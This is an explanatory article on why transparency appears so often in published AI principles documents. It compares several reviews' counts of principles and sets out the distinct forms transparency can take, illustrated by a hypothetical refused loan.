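# Transparency as an AI principle: why so many documents state it and what the wording hides

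## What AI principles documents are and why they speak of transparency

An AI principles document is a published statement of the values that an organisation thinks should guide the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It usually has no legal force. Companies, ministries, international bodies, professional societies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of these documents, most of them since 2016. A typical one lists fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and a few other values, with some explanation of each. Transparency is usually on the list, and in the largest counts it appears more often than any other principle. It is a broad term for making something about an AI system, its maker or its use known to someone.

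Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Global AI Ethics Documents* that these documents, unlike academic articles, often carry the official view of the organisation behind them. They also differ from codes of ethics in the strict sense, which guide the members of a particular group and which outsiders can use to judge what to expect of, for instance, a physician. Many AI principles documents have no such membership and name clusters of ethical issues without setting rules for behaviour. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, read 84 of them and found that 24 were addressed to the issuers themselves, their members or their staff, 27 were addressed to several groups, and 13 had no stated audience. A principle without an addressee is hard to break because nobody in particular has agreed to follow it.

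### Who issued them, and when

Research and professional bodies were among the earliest issuers. In January 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, issued a Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published its AI Principles the same month. The British software company Sage followed in June with five principles for business, according to dates compiled by Jobin and colleagues. Other companies soon issued their own. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, counted 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, and companies had issued more of them than any other type of organisation.

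Most of the known documents date from 2017 to 2019. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 documents from 37 countries and found that 129 came from those three years, which they call the "AI ethics boom", with 61 from 2018 alone. They started from two existing inventories, so they may have found fewer documents from after 2019 partly because those inventories were no longer being updated. The earlier rise is better supported, since 88% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues read appeared after 2016.

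Companies and governments write most of these documents, in roughly equal numbers. Jobin and colleagues counted 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, with smaller groups from universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profit organisations and professional societies, and one each from a trade union federation and a political party. In Corrêa and colleagues' larger collection, companies and governments each produced 24% of the documents. The public share is higher in Schiff and colleagues' collection, at 54 of 112 documents, probably because they included national policy strategies. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Some of that gap comes from the researchers' search methods, since Corrêa and colleagues could read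 only five languages and suspect they missed documents as a result.

A few documents recur throughout the literature. Most of the large company statements date from 2018, when Google, IBM and Facebook were among the issuers. The German software company SAP published its guiding principles that year, along with proposals for an ethics steering committee and an advisory board. IBM called its document Principles for Trust and Transparency. Microsoft's The Future Computed argued that AI had to mature before anyone could write rules to govern it.

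Governments and international bodies followed. The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group's first draft drew more than 500 public comments. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list transparency as one of seven requirements.

Six weeks later, in May 2019, ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019). It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and one of its five principles is transparency and explainability. The OECD revised the text in 2024, largely in response to generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The standard then had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024).

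UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) received the widest endorsement. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Many of their governments had never issued an AI principles document of their own.

### The problem that transparency is meant to answer

People affected by the results of an AI system often cannot find out enough to question them, and sometimes do not know that a system is in use. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used personal data without consent to profile people and target them with election advertising. Until the case became a scandal in 2018, voters who saw the advertisements had little way of knowing that they were based on profiles. Notification remedies this lack of knowledge by telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or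 are subject to its decision.

People can know that a system exists without knowing how it works. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the second is technical illiteracy, and the third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates.

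COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, is a well-known case of secrecy. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016, journalists who had compared its scores with later records reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program was almost twice as likely to give a higher-risk label to black defendants as to white defendants. The journalists could study the scores, but neither they nor the defendants could inspect how the program weighed the facts of a case.

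If the company had published its code, most defendants still could not have read it, a problem Burrell calls technical illiteracy. A plain-language explanation would have helped them more.

Machine learning adds a difficulty that neither openness nor technical training removes. A programmer writes the decision rules of ordinary software, whereas a machine-learning algorithm derives them from examples and can produce a model that its own makers struggle to follow. A bank engineer with full access to a large credit-scoring network finds a mass of numerical weights. Individual weights need not correspond to reasons the bank could give a rejected applicant, such as an unsteady income. A company can be willing to explain such a model and still lack a reliable method for doing so.

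The word "transparency" therefore covers a notice on a website, the release of a trade secret, a letter in plain language and an unsolved research problem. An organisation that promises it may mean any of these.

UNESCO's member states say that transparency and explainability are often preconditions for respecting human rights, because a person who cannot learn the basis of a decision may be unable to challenge it effectively, and so may be denied a fair trial or a remedy. On this reasoning, transparency is valuable mainly as a means of protecting other rights. It helps a rejected applicant only if someone also has the power to correct the decision, so the UNESCO text includes an option to put one's case to a staff member who can do so.

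Concern about opacity grew during the same years as the number of AI principles documents. In the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, transparency was not among the ten most cited principles of 2014, but by 2018 it had become the dominant topic. They suggest that public controversies may have shifted attention between principles, and mention COMPAS, Cambridge Analytica and the death of a person struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The dates fit, but few documents from 2014 survive for comparison, and nobody has shown that these events caused the change.

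### Principles, soft law and legal duties

A principle names a value that its issuer endorses. The sentence "AI systems should be transparent" does not specify who must tell what to whom, or what happens if they don't. Most principles documents are what lawyers call soft law, meaning guidelines and commitments that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) contrast soft law with hard law, which is binding regulation. They add that soft law can persuade and can influence decisions in practice much as binding rules do.

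The main international documents are soft law too. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, though the governments behind it are expected to "do their best" to carry it out. UNESCO's member states agreed to apply its recommendation voluntarily. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the 200 documents they reviewed as soft law. This is partly because only states can make binding rules, but that explains little, since even among the government documents only 18.7% proposed legally binding regulation.

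Researchers disagree about how much soft law changes. Schiff and colleagues describe an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave 11 ethical scenarios from software work to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants who had received a copy of the ACM's code of ethics made no significantly different decisions from those who had not. The experiment tested how a professional code affected individuals' decisions in hypothetical cases, so it is weak evidence about companies that publish their own principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds more broadly that there is little evidence that these documents meaningfully affect how organisations design AI systems. They may still have effects that nobody has measured. Ienca and Vayena think soft law is useful but warn against treating it as a substitute for mandatory rules. They consider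 self-regulation by companies especially open to that use because of the conflict of interest.

Hard law can impose transparency duties and conduct duties. A transparency duty is a legally enforceable requirement to disclose, notify, explain or report. A conduct duty is a legally enforceable requirement to take, or refrain from, some action other than informing. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants might have a transparency duty to tell them about the software and a conduct duty to stop using any ranking that puts women at an unjustified disadvantage. The employer could fully meet the transparency duty without changing the ranking.

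The same holds for the developer of a new model. A law may require the company to publish the results of its safety tests, or it may forbid release until the model has passed one. Publication can still affect conduct, since a company that must publish bad results has a reason to improve them. That reason is stronger if customers, journalists or regulators read the results and can harm the company by responding to them. A ban on release does not depend on readers in the same way, but someone has to enforce it.

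The contrast between informing and acting already exists in the voluntary texts. UNESCO's member states recommend telling users when a product or service is provided with the help of AI, and they recommend that nobody use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour. The OECD text has one principle on providing information and another on safety, which includes means to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. None of these recommendations is legally binding, but binding rules of both kinds now exist, including some in the European Union's AI Act.

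Why do organisations with interests as different as those of Google, a data protection authority and a trade union federation state this principle so often, and what may a reader wrongly take it to promise? Ienca and Vayena found that most guidelines share the principle that AI should be transparent but leave unclear whether publishing source code, publishing the underlying data or some other step would achieve this. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD's commentary on its own principle, states that transparency does not in general extend to publishing source code, though a reader might well expect it to.

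## Is transparency really the most common principle?

Transparency ranks first in two reviews of AI principles documents, which cover 84 and 200 documents, but fourth in two others, which cover 36 and 21. All four use the same basic method. Researchers read each document, label the values in it, group similar labels under one principle and count the documents that contain each principle. The ranking therefore depends on which documents they collect and how they group the labels, and the teams made different choices about both.

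### The main counts

For several years the most extensive systematic count was in *Artificial Intelligence*. Jobin and colleagues searched four web pages that link to ethics documents, ran keyword searches on Google and followed citations, continuing to look for new documents until 23 April 2019. Two reviewers labelled the texts independently to limit the influence of any one reader's judgement. Transparency appeared in 73 of 84 documents (87%), justice and fairness in 68 (81%), responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

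Corrêa and colleagues later did a similar count on 200 documents. They started with two inventories of 167 and 90 entries, removed the duplicates, and searched the web for more documents. Team members divided up the labelling, and one of them then reviewed all of it for consistency. Transparency again came first, in 82.5% of the documents, followed by reliability and safety at 78%. That lead of nine documents is 4.5 percentage points, smaller than the 6-point lead Jobin and colleagues found.

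Fjeld and colleagues (2020) found a different order in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to compare in one chart, and excluded any that dealt with a single application such as facial recognition. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary of the results, fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all of the documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each (35 documents), and transparency and explainability in 94% (34 documents). Transparency therefore ranked fourth, although only two documents lacked it.

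The gap is wider in the smallest review. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examined 21 documents that had proved relevant to international debate. The selection excluded most national documents and company policies, but kept well-known lists such as those of Google, Microsoft and IBM. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 documents (81%). Transparency appeared in 15 (71%), the same number as safety and the common good. Corrêa and colleagues give these shares as 77% and 68%, apparently because they divided the same counts by 22, the number of documents in the published version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020).

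Two further reviews put transparency at or near the top. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon) covers 40 English-language documents from 2016 to 2019, chosen in similar numbers from public bodies, experts and companies. Transparency ranks first, appearing in 97.5% of the documents according to one table and 95% according to another. The lower figure fits the paper's breakdown by issuer, which adds up to 38 documents. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (Franzke, 2022) covers 70 documents from 2017 to 2020 and found that the most common appeals were to transparency, privacy and security.

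| Review | Documents | Share with transparency | Rank | Highest-ranked other principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 82.5% | 1st | Reliability and safety, 78% |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 1st | Justice and fairness, 81% |
| Rudschies and colleagues | 40 | 95% | 1st | Privacy, 87.5% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 4th | Fairness, 100% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 71% | Joint 4th | Accountability, fairness and privacy, 81% each |

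Transparency is clearly among the most common principles, since every team found it in a large majority of documents. The evidence that it is the most common is weaker. Rudschies and colleagues also compared the core principles proposed by four research groups, including those of Jobin, Fjeld and Hagendorff, and found that justice and fairness was the only principle all four included.

### How grouping affects the ranking

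Jobin and colleagues grouped eight labels under transparency: transparency itself, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing. Some of these are close in meaning, but a company can communicate a lot about a product without making the product's decisions easier to explain. If six of the 73 documents counted under transparency qualified only through a loose label such as "communication" or "showing", removing them would leave transparency with 67 and put fairness first with 68. The published totals do not list such documents separately.

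A lead of five documents could also depend on a few organisations that published more than once. The 84 documents include three reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). An organisation with several documents in the set has more influence on the total than an organisation with one.

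Transparency's category is broad, but breadth alone does not predict how the categories rank. Justice and fairness is a broader category, with sixteen labels ranging from equality and non-discrimination to accessibility, remedy and redress, yet it comes second. Responsibility has four labels and the avoidance of harm has nine, but each appears in 60 documents.

The number of labels is only a rough guide, however, because one common word can add more documents than ten rare ones. Reviews that report the parts of a category separately allow a better test. Hagendorff recorded explainability separately from transparency and found it in 10 documents, seven of which also discussed transparency. The other three were a design guide from IBM, the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association) and a report by the research group AI4People. Combining the two categories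 gives transparency 18 documents and moves it from joint fourth to first.

Hagendorff grouped inclusion with solidarity and social cohesion, whereas Jobin and colleagues treated it as part of fairness. Adding Hagendorff's inclusion category to fairness brings fairness to 18 documents also, which ties it with transparency.

Grouping related principles also added more documents to transparency than to fairness in Fjeld and colleagues' review. They divided their transparency theme into eight narrower principles. When narrower principles were counted separately, non-discrimination appeared in 89% of documents, explainability in 78% and transparency in 72%. Grouping raised the transparency theme from 28 documents, the number for explainability alone, to 34. It raised the fairness theme from 32, the number for non-discrimination alone, to 36. In both reviews, however, fairness started closer to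 the maximum and had less room to grow.

The best evidence against the breadth explanation comes from Rudschies and colleagues. They counted transparency separately from explainability, which appeared in 77.5% of their documents, and transparency still came first. But they counted a principle whether it was in a document's formal list or only implicit in the text. Hagendorff required at least a paragraph of explicit discussion, except in very short documents. This stricter rule may explain much of the gap between 95% and 71%, although the two samples also differ.

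Even with a fixed rule, reviewers have to interpret what they read. The OECD's principle is called "transparency and explainability", yet Hagendorff's table marks the OECD document as covering transparency but not explainability. Reviewers also differ on where to put auditability, which means that an outside party can examine a system and check claims about it. Corrêa and colleagues first treated it as a separate principle and later merged it into transparency, while Hagendorff grouped auditing with human oversight and control. A document that calls for independent audits and says nothing else about openness could therefore count towards transparency in Corrêa and colleagues' review but not in Hagendorff's.

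Grouping can therefore determine which principle ranks first when the leaders are a few documents apart, but it cannot explain why transparency is common. Transparency still appeared in 15 of 21 documents under the strictest counting rule and without counting explainability.

### Differences between governments, companies and civil society

An overall ranking also hides differences between issuers. In Corrêa and colleagues' collection, transparency is the most common principle in government documents, appearing in 89.5% of them (about 43 of 48). Company documents most often mention reliability, a category that also includes safety, security and trustworthiness (87.5%, about 42 of 48). Civil society documents most often mention fairness (88.2%, about 30 of 34). The article names only the leading principle for each of these three types of issuer, so transparency may be one document behind reliability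 among companies, or many.

In Rudschies and colleagues' sample, by contrast, transparency is the most common principle among companies too. It appears in 11 of the 12 company documents, ahead of privacy in 10 and safety and security in 8. The two results may differ because this sample is small and its safety category did not include reliability or trustworthiness. A broader category might have moved safety up. Among the expert documents, transparency ties for first with privacy and responsibility.

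In this sample, companies endorsed transparency about as often as everyone else but were much less likely to mention explainability. Explainability appears in 13 of the 14 documents from public bodies but in only 6 of the 12 from companies. Only 3 of the company documents ask that AI systems be intelligible to the people who deploy, use or oversee them, compared with 9 of the public ones. A review that merges the two principles would not show this difference. The numbers are small, so the result would need confirmation from a larger sample that also counts the two principles separately.

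A principle's rank can depend on who issued the documents being counted. Rudschies and colleagues found freedom in 10 of 14 public documents, 9 of 14 expert documents and no company documents. That is 47.5% of all the documents, below the 50% that reviewers often use to identify common ground. Without the company documents, it would be 68%. Similarly, transparency's lead in the 200 documents depends partly on how many came from governments.

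The answer also depends on the year. In the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, accountability was the leading principle in 2017, but transparency replaced it in 2018. Publication also peaked in 2018, so that year has a large influence on the total.

### What a mention cannot show

These counts give every document equal weight, whatever its length. Hagendorff found that among the 21 documents, Microsoft's list of principles had 75 words, while the longer of the IEEE's two guides had more than 108,000. Both count once for transparency. Microsoft's list covers six issues in about twelve words each, which is too few to tell readers what the company intended to disclose.

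Two documents can also call for different things and both be counted as endorsing transparency. In the preprint of their review, Corrêa and colleagues compare two such documents, an ethical framework from the Chinese technology company Tencent and a guide from the accounting firm PwC. The Tencent framework calls for audits of algorithms and protection of people's right to know, which implies that someone has a duty to explain, though it does not specify who. The PwC guide recommends that people be able to look at the underlying models and data, and that explanations be adapted to different audiences, such as regulators and consumers. It does not mention audits, rights or duties.

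The number of documents that mention a principle also does not measure its priority. Most of these reviews count transparency the same way whether it heads a list or appears in passing near the end. Priority matters when principles conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy requires that people have more control over their data. They found that the documents left it unclear which principles should prevail in such conflicts. A frequency count cannot settle this. If 73 documents mention transparency and 47 mention privacy, it does not follow that a developer should publish information that would expose someone's personal data.

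Rudschies and colleagues object to deriving "minimum requirements" from frequency. They argue that such a list reflects the views of whoever publishes most and leaves out principles that are controversial but may still matter. One of their examples is sustainability, which appears in 8 of the 14 public documents but only 2 of the 12 from companies, even though companies could have a substantial influence on it. This is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a guide to what is ethically important. The ranking is still useful as a description of what organisations choose to write, and most of the reviewers used it mainly for that.

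The counts also don't show whether the documents are legally binding. Almost all of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected are soft law. Only nine of the 48 government documents (18.7%) propose binding rules, and they appear to be the only ones in the entire collection that do. Six of the nine came from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Since 43 government documents mention transparency, at least 34 do so without proposing a binding rule on any subject. The other nine may propose binding rules, either about transparency or about something else. Of all 200 documents, 56% only make recommendations, and just 2% include practical tools for putting the principles into effect.

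### Whose documents the counts cover

The samples lean heavily towards rich Western countries. Western Europe and North America supplied 132 of the 200 documents in Corrêa and colleagues' review, while India and the whole of Africa supplied one each. China supplied 11 and the United States 58, although China published more AI-related papers in 2019 (about 102,000, compared with about 74,000). None of the team's five working languages was Asian, so a Chinese or Japanese document could enter the collection only in translation. Governments and companies probably translate the documents they want foreigners to read, and these may differ from the ones they write for a domestic audience.

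How much this affects transparency is uncertain. The five most common principles are the same in Europe and North America. In the Asian documents, the principle of doing good and avoiding harm replaces accountability, which falls to sixth, but transparency remains in the top five. This is some evidence that transparency is also popular outside the West, though the sample is small and mostly translated. There are too few documents from Africa and South America to draw any conclusions.

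### The ranking since generative AI

Most of the documents in these reviews are older than the generative AI systems now in wide use. Jobin and colleagues stopped searching in April 2019, Rudschies's sample ends in 2019 and Franzke's in 2020, and most of Corrêa and colleagues' documents date from before 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The reviews therefore provide little evidence of how often transparency appears in principles written for chatbots and image generators, and given the change between 2017 and 2018, the earlier ranking of principles may not have lasted.

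Truthfulness is one principle that may have become more common. It was among the least mentioned in the 200 documents, but Corrêa and colleagues argue that the growth of generative AI has made it more urgent and much of the older discussion outdated. Anyone doing a new count would also have to decide where truthfulness ends and transparency begins. Corrêa and colleagues' definition of truthfulness includes that AI systems should not deceive the people who interact with them. A recommendation that chatbots identify themselves as machines would fit that definition, but other reviewers would probably count it as transparency because it is a form of notification.

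## The different things that transparency can mean

Reviewers count a document under transparency whether its issuer promises a website notice or the release of source code. Some issuers acknowledge this range. The OECD notes that the term "carries multiple meanings" and that its principle focuses first on disclosing when AI is in use. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) writes that transparency "can take many forms", including explainability, interpretability and disclosure.

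Transparency can also differ in who is able to observe whom. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on a classification by Heald, in which superiors may observe their subordinates, or people subject to decisions may observe those who make them. For example, a bank may examine a loan applicant's finances, and the applicant may be able to examine the bank's decision. AI principles documents mostly promise that people will be able to observe the organisations that build or use AI.

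That promise can take at least eight forms, which differ in who informs whom, about what and when.

| Form | Who informs whom | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The organisation using the system tells the person who deals with it or is subject to its decision | That an AI system is in use | During the contact or with the decision |
| Disclosure about the system | The developer tells buyers, regulators or the public | Purpose, training data, test results, known limitations | At release and after major changes |
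| Disclosure about the organisation | The developer or the organisation using the system tells the public or a regulator | Who is responsible, and why they use the system | On adoption and when arrangements change |
| Explanation of a decision | The organisation that made the decision tells the person affected | The reasons for one result | After the decision, often on request |
| Interpretability | Nobody has to inform anyone, but people who inspect the model can follow it | How the model turns inputs into results | Mostly settled when the developer designs the model |
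| Open release | The developer gives files to anyone who wants them | Code, training data or weights (the numerical values a model has learned) | At release |
| Access for auditors | The developer or the organisation using the system admits an outside examiner | Whatever the examiner needs to check claims | Before launch or at intervals |
| Regular reporting | The organisation using the system tells the public or a regulator | Numbers of decisions, errors and complaints | Every year, for example |

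### A refused loan

Suppose Dana asks a bank for a €10,000 loan to replace her car. The bank buys a credit score from an outside company, whose model gives her 570 points. The bank's software rejects everyone below 600, and no employee reads her application. The bank writes to say it cannot offer her the loan.

Dana does not know that the scoring company's records include an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another person with the same name. Without that bill, she would have scored 620. The model also gives lower scores to part-time workers like her, even though they repay as reliably as full-time workers. And in the spring the bank raised its cut-off from 550 to 600 because its directors wanted to lend less.

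With notification, Dana would learn that an automated score had decided her application. She could then start asking questions, but she would still know nothing about the phone bill, the treatment of part-time workers or the new cut-off. What the notice covers also matters, because if she had applied through a chatbot, the bank could have told her that she was talking to a machine without mentioning the score.

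The scoring company could also publish a description of its model. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed methods for documenting AI. Developers following these methods would often record a model's type and version, how they trained and tested it, its intended uses and the uses to avoid. Dana might learn from such a description that the model underrates part-time workers, if the company had tested for that. She would not learn about the phone bill, because the description covers the model in general, not her file.

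She might never see the description. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency because a company can record everything about a system and show outsiders none of it. Even when documents are published, ordinary people may not know they exist. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Only 29% of the ordinary users knew of system cards, in which developers describe a system and its risks, compared with 73% of the people who build AI products.

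The bank set the higher cut-off, so Dana would not find it in a description of the model. She needs disclosure about the organisation. The European Commission's expert group asks for this in its guidelines, according to PANELFIT, a European project on research ethics and data protection. The group wants organisations to make clear how far a system shapes their decisions and why they deploy it, which it calls business model transparency. Corrêa and colleagues also separate the transparency of an organisation from the transparency of an algorithm. If the bank disclosed its lending policy, Dana would learn that her score would have been high enough a few months earlier, but not why she scored 570.

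An accurate explanation of the decision would help her most. She would learn that an unpaid phone bill had lowered her score by 50 points and that she would have qualified without it, so she could ask the company to correct its records. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about one of its judgments, describes a similar real case. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would make it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

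Even so, an explanation of one person's decision gives little information about decisions on other people. Dana could get the phone bill removed, receive her loan and never discover that the model underrates part-time workers as a group. She would also have to trust that the explanation was accurate, which is doubtful for some of the methods that produce explanations after a decision is made.

Interpretability would help if the company's model were a short table of points. The company's staff could see that an unpaid bill takes off 50 points and part-time work takes off 30, and Dana could calculate her own score if they gave her a copy. She would then know that part-time work had counted against her, but not whether it should have. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) treats these as two meanings of transparent AI. One is that people can know how and why a model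 behaved as it did. The other is that its makers can show that the process and the result were justified.

With an open release, Dana could ask a friend with the right skills to run the model on her details. The model would return 620 instead of 570, so she would know that the company had used different information about her. She would still need her own file to find the phone bill. Publishing the training data could also expose other borrowers' finances.

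*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three things people can know about an algorithm: what it does as a whole, how the code carries it out, and what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion. Published code provides the second kind of knowledge and may help with the first. Dana's problem concerns the third, because it arose when the program read someone else's bill.

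An auditor with access to thousands of past decisions could compare part-time and full-time workers who later repaid their loans, and show that the model had underrated the part-time ones. Dana's own explanation would not reveal this. The finding would help Dana if the auditor published it or could require the company to change the model. But an auditor who looks for patterns may never open her file, so the wrong phone bill could stay in it.

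Regular reports from a bank would let a customer who was refused a car loan compare one year with another. If the bank published how many applications it refused, she might see that refusals had risen sharply since the spring and suspect a change of policy. If it also published how many refusals it reversed after complaints, she could judge whether a complaint was worth making. The figures would not explain her own refusal, and they might appear months after she needed the car.

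Two organisations each hold part of the answer to Dana's question, "Why did you refuse me?" The scoring company knows why she received 570 points, and the bank knows why 570 was too few. Brännström and colleagues encountered this kind of division when they assessed an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. To address it, they define transparency as a relation between a system and a person. The system is transparent to the person to the degree that its structure makes it possible to answer the questions that the person's role entitles them to ask. By this definition, the same scoring system could be transparent to an auditor and opaque to Dana.

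The definition usefully connects information to what people can do with it. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other legal rights often determine what transparency must include. If Dana has a right to correct errors, she needs to see her records. If she has a right not to suffer discrimination, she needs to know which factors the model used. The definition deliberately leaves out whether she would understand the answers, so a system could meet it and still leave her confused.

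### Cases that separate the forms

A developer can publish everything about a model without anyone being able to interpret it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his colleagues, who call the disclosure of source code "at best a partial solution", partly because machine learning can produce rules that no human can explain. If the scoring company used a large neural network and released every weight, anyone could run the model, but nobody might be able to tell from the weights why Dana received 570 points. Researchers could still learn something from the release by changing one detail of an application at a time and recording how the score changed.

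Conversely, a simple, interpretable model makes a good explanation possible, but someone still has to provide one. If the company used a table of points but kept it as a trade secret, its staff could fully interpret the model, but Dana would learn nothing from it.

A company can also give clear explanations of a system that nobody has announced. Suppose the scoring company answered every request within a day, accurately and in plain language, but the bank never told applicants about the score. Few applicants would ask for an explanation. The right to require an explanation in the Austrian case has the same weakness, because it is of little use to someone who does not know that an automated decision took place.

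An audit can give someone access to a system's records without making them public. The auditor may see every record under a confidentiality agreement and report only to the bank or a regulator. The public would know no more than before, and most people would hesitate to call the system transparent. Dana might still gain more from this than from a published description of the model if the auditor could order the company to stop underrating part-time workers. If the auditor could only advise, the company could ignore the findings without anyone outside noticing.

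### How often documents name a specific form

Fjeld and colleagues provide the best evidence of which forms of transparency the documents contain. They counted how often each of the eight narrower principles within the transparency theme appeared in 36 documents, and found that general words were common but specific commitments rare.

| Narrower principle | Documents | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
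| Explainability | 28 | 78% |
| Transparency | 26 | 72% |
| Open source data and algorithms | 10 | 28% |
| Notice of interaction with an AI system | 9 | 25% |
| Notice that an AI system has made a decision about a person | 7 | 19% |
| Regular reporting | 6 | 17% |
| Right to information | 4 | 11% |
| Open government procurement | 1 | 3% |

Suppose 36 banks each adopted a different one of these documents and did only what it specifically required. Twenty-eight would be committed to explainability, but only seven would have to tell Dana that an automated system had made a decision about her, and only four would recognise her right to information. The single document on open procurement would not help her, because it concerns what governments buy.

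More of the documents support open source than support telling people about a decision. This is surprising, because a notice takes one sentence, while an open release may give a company's product to its competitors. Part of the reason may be that the open-source category includes both data and algorithms, so a document could count towards it by asking governments to share data for research, without asking any company to publish a model.

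These figures do not show that the other 29 issuers opposed notifying people of decisions. Some may have thought that the word "transparent" already covered it, and a document with only a sentence on each principle has little room for details. The count for explainability may also include some detailed promises to explain individual decisions alongside bare mentions of the word. Audits are missing from the table because Fjeld and colleagues counted them under accountability. The figures do show that endorsing transparency does not imply requiring any particular form of it.

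Issuers who do go into detail disagree about what organisations should disclose. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin and colleagues list nine different subjects:

- the use of AI
- source code
- the use of data
- the evidence for using AI
- the limitations of a system
- laws
- who is responsible
- investments in AI
- possible impact

The review cites seven documents that call for organisations to disclose limitations, four that call for disclosure of data use and three for source code. It cites no more than two for any other subject. These citations may be examples rather than a complete count, but they suggest that even the most common subject appears in only about a tenth of the 73 documents that mention transparency.

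The issuers also disagree about methods. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations are the main supporters of audits, while companies propose most of the technical solutions. The choice of method affects who controls the information, since an audit brings in an outsider and a company can run a technical tool by itself. Two documents suggest making it easier for staff to report wrongdoing, which could inform the public even if the organisation wanted to keep it quiet.

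Of the two definitions that Corrêa and colleagues compare, only Tencent's includes audits and a right to know. If it applied to Dana's bank, she would have a right to information about the scoring system's purpose, function, limitations and impact, but the bank would explain its refusal only "when appropriate". Under PwC's definition, people should be able to see the reasoning behind every decision, in terms that suit the person asking. A bank that followed it could tell Dana more about her case than a bank that followed Tencent's. But if the bank refused to explain its reasoning, PwC's definition would give her no right to rely on.

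Corrêa and colleagues also mention the Finnish technology company Tieto, whose guidelines promise systems that can explain themselves. This assigns part of the explaining to the software without specifying whom Dana should contact if the explanation is wrong.

Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*, divide transparency differently to compare four government and international texts. They distinguish event transparency, which concerns particular data, results and impacts, from process transparency, which concerns the logic and governance behind a system. They found that the texts pay more attention to events than to processes. However, the two categories are hard to apply. They class the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* under event transparency, but the passage they cite asks for clear descriptions of how a system functions overall, which seems closer to their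 definition of process transparency.

### Is the word too broad to be useful?

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) argues that "transparency" has too many meanings to express a precise policy aim. The paper gives seven definitions from different fields. In data collection, the word means telling consumers how a company gathers their data. In work on reproducibility, it means publishing enough detail for others to repeat a result. In work on fairness, it means disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups.

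As a result, they say, policymakers make vague demands and engineers build solutions that may not address the original concern. A legislator might call for transparency so that people like Dana receive reasons, and an engineer might respond by publishing the settings used to train the model. Both could then call the system transparent, even though Dana would know no more than before.

Better definitions would solve only part of this problem, because the people involved also want different things. Mei and colleagues note that an organisation deploying a system may want to steer users toward some action, while users want to judge whether the system is trustworthy. The same explanation can serve either purpose. The organisation usually chooses what to disclose, and it can overwhelm people with technical details they cannot use.

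Mei and colleagues propose a user-centred ideal to guide more precise demands. Information should be honest, understandable to the person receiving it and relevant to that person's own experience of the system. But "user" is ambiguous too. In Dana's case, the bank uses the model and she is the subject of its decision, though Mei and colleagues call a loan applicant a user in one of their examples.

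Others have made similar complaints about terminology. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), a review of documents from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, finds many ambiguous terms and recommends precise definitions. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) finds that technologists have not agreed on a definition of transparency and that policymakers use the related terms differently. It then uses the word "in the broadest possible sense", which suggests that even people who know the problem find a broad term convenient.

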